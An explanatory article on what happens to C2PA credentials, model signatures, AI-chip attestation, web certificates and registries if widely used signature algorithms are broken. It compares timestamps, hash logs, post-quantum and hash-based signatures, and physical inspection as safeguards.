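A stamp added after the algorithm has failed cannot prove that a picture is genuine, because the forgery may already exist. The safe date is now uncertain because, as the companies pointed out, the weaknesses have always existed, and another country's intelligence agency might have found them years ago. An archive that stamps its pictures in 2027 can rule out later forgeries, but not one made by someone who knew of the weaknesses in 2025.

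Logged hashes give stronger protection, because a hash chain doesn't rely on elliptic curves or RSA. If a public log recorded the picture's hash in 2025, a forger can't insert another entry for that year without changing the root. The forger might recover the log operator's signing key and sign a false root, but anyone who had saved the original root would notice. In the 1990s, the company Surety began printing hashes of its timestamp records in *The New York Times*, so altered records would not match the hashes in library copies of the newspaper.

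Two of these safeguards are close to being registries. A timestamp relies on one authority to vouch for the time, and the original stamp on a picture doesn't help if that authority also used the broken algorithm. An archive becomes a registry if it records only that a signature passed its check in 2027. If it also keeps the old signature, certificate and revocation records, later checkers can repeat the check and need to trust the archive less. The public log is the least like a registry, as long as people outside the operator's control keep copies of its roots.

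### How quickly can each system switch?

Replacing an algorithm means changing the programs that sign and the programs that check. The checking programs must also stop accepting the old algorithm, or a forger can keep using it.

| System | Common signature algorithms | Who has to act | What is hardest to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | RSA, P-256, P-384 | Certificate authorities, websites and browser makers | Devices that no longer receive updates |
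| C2PA | RSA, P-256, P-384, P-521, Ed25519 | C2PA, product makers and everyone who writes a checking program | Pictures already signed |
| Model signing | P-256 by default with Sigstore; other choices with a company's own keys | Publishers, Sigstore and downloaders | Models whose publishers have gone |
| Attestation by AI servers | P-256 for Intel processors; P-384 for AMD processors and NVIDIA's H100 | Chip makers and server owners | Keys and circuits fixed in the chip |

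Websites can switch signature schemes most easily because new website certificates have been valid for at most 200 days since March 2026, so nearly every site already has to replace its certificate within seven months. One obstacle is that an ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, against 64 for P-256, and opening a connection involves several signatures. Browser makers and Cloudflare are therefore working on certificates that use Merkle trees to avoid most of the extra signatures.

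Old trust lists are a bigger obstacle. Hurst explains that if an attacker can forge certificates under an authority's old key, every device that still trusts that key is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement. Transparency logs might not expose the forgery, because most sign their promises with P-256. A forger who could break that curve could fake both the certificate and the promises Chrome requires, leaving no log entry for monitors to find. Government deadlines don't guarantee speed either. US agencies had until December 2009 to start signing their internet address records, and Hurst notes that NIST can still find federal domains with unsigned records.

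C2PA's 2025 specification allows seven signature algorithms, four based on elliptic curves (ES256, ES384, ES512 and Ed25519) and three on RSA (PS256, PS384 and PS512). None is post-quantum. If Valsorda is right, Ed25519 and signatures with P-256 keys are unsafe, while the larger curves and RSA could still be used for a while. If RSA and all elliptic curves are weak, as Prince suggests people should assume, C2PA has no safe algorithm until it adds a new one. The new algorithm's longer signatures would matter little, since a manifest already takes up a few kilobytes.

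When C2PA deprecates an algorithm, products must stop signing with it, but checking programs may still accept older signatures. This suits an aging algorithm, but it would allow backdated forgeries if the algorithm were broken. Checking programs would then have to require a sound timestamp from before the break. C2PA can't make every program do this at once, as Nikon's revocation showed.

Model publishers can switch to a new signature scheme without changing their models. NVIDIA could sign its whole catalogue again, and the new signatures would be valid for every copy that customers already have. A hospital that saved a model's hash when it downloaded the file can use that hash to recognise the same file later, without the signature.

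### Algorithms fixed in silicon

Chips are the hardest to change because engineers deliberately make parts of them permanent. One chip-metering design puts its public keys in permanent memory and its signature circuit in silicon, so no one, including the owner, can swap the keys or reprogram the circuit. If the algorithm fails, a forger could sign messages that the chip accepts as genuine, and the only repair is a new chip.

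Chips that can load new firmware are easier to fix, provided the maker acts before the old algorithm fails. The chip checks each update's signature, so anyone who can forge that signature can send updates too. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports an NSA warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Hurst advises buyers to ask a vendor to demonstrate how to change the algorithm that checks firmware, since the change may require replacing the whole circuit board.

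Designers could instead choose a signature that depends on nothing except a hash function. The simplest version works like this:

1. The signer picks 256 pairs of secret random numbers and publishes the hashes of all 512.
2. To sign a message, the signer hashes it, which gives 256 bits. For each bit, the signer reveals the first number of a pair if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1.
3. The checker hashes the revealed numbers and compares them with the published hashes.

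A forger would have to find numbers that produce the published hashes. Each set of secret numbers can sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal more of them. NIST's SLH-DSA standard (2024) combines many such keys in trees so that a signer can use one public key for an enormous number of messages. Its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes, which is awkward for a website but acceptable for a firmware update every three months. A chip could also accept a message only if it carries two valid signatures based on different branches of mathematics.

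Making algorithms replaceable creates a political problem. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats the ability to swap them as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is sensible for an office computer. But when an AI chip is sold to another country, whoever can sign a new algorithm for the chip may also be able to sign new rules for it. Buyers who fear a remote off-switch will therefore prefer permanent circuits, which nobody can repair if the algorithm fails.

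### Would a registry have been safer?

Nobody has reported a forged C2PA credential, model signature or attestation made using the December discoveries. The announcement gives no reason to discard existing signatures, and it doesn't show that hashes are weak. But it shows that people can lose confidence in algorithms within a week, without learning which one is at fault. Anthropic and OpenAI expect other laboratories to make similar discoveries. A governance scheme that must last for decades therefore needs a plan for replacing its algorithms, and somebody with the authority to carry it out.

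An online registry would also be vulnerable. The EU's planned database will have to authenticate its officials and the companies that file, and its users will reach it through a web certificate. Someone who could forge that certificate could show visitors a false copy or capture a company's password. But a registry can recover without relying on the broken signatures. Its operator can shut the website, restore a backup, telephone the people who filed and correct the entries. Britain could confirm its 136 algorithm records this way in a few days. A blockchain's maintainers have no way to contact a coin's anonymous owner to find out which of two valid signatures is genuine.

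Paper records and physical inspections don't depend on this mathematics. Forgers who recovered a chip's key could fake its replies to location checks, but an inspector who opened the rack would still find the chip missing. A clamp on a power cable would still measure current, but inspectors would need to carry the readings home on paper or find another way to authenticate any they sent over the internet.
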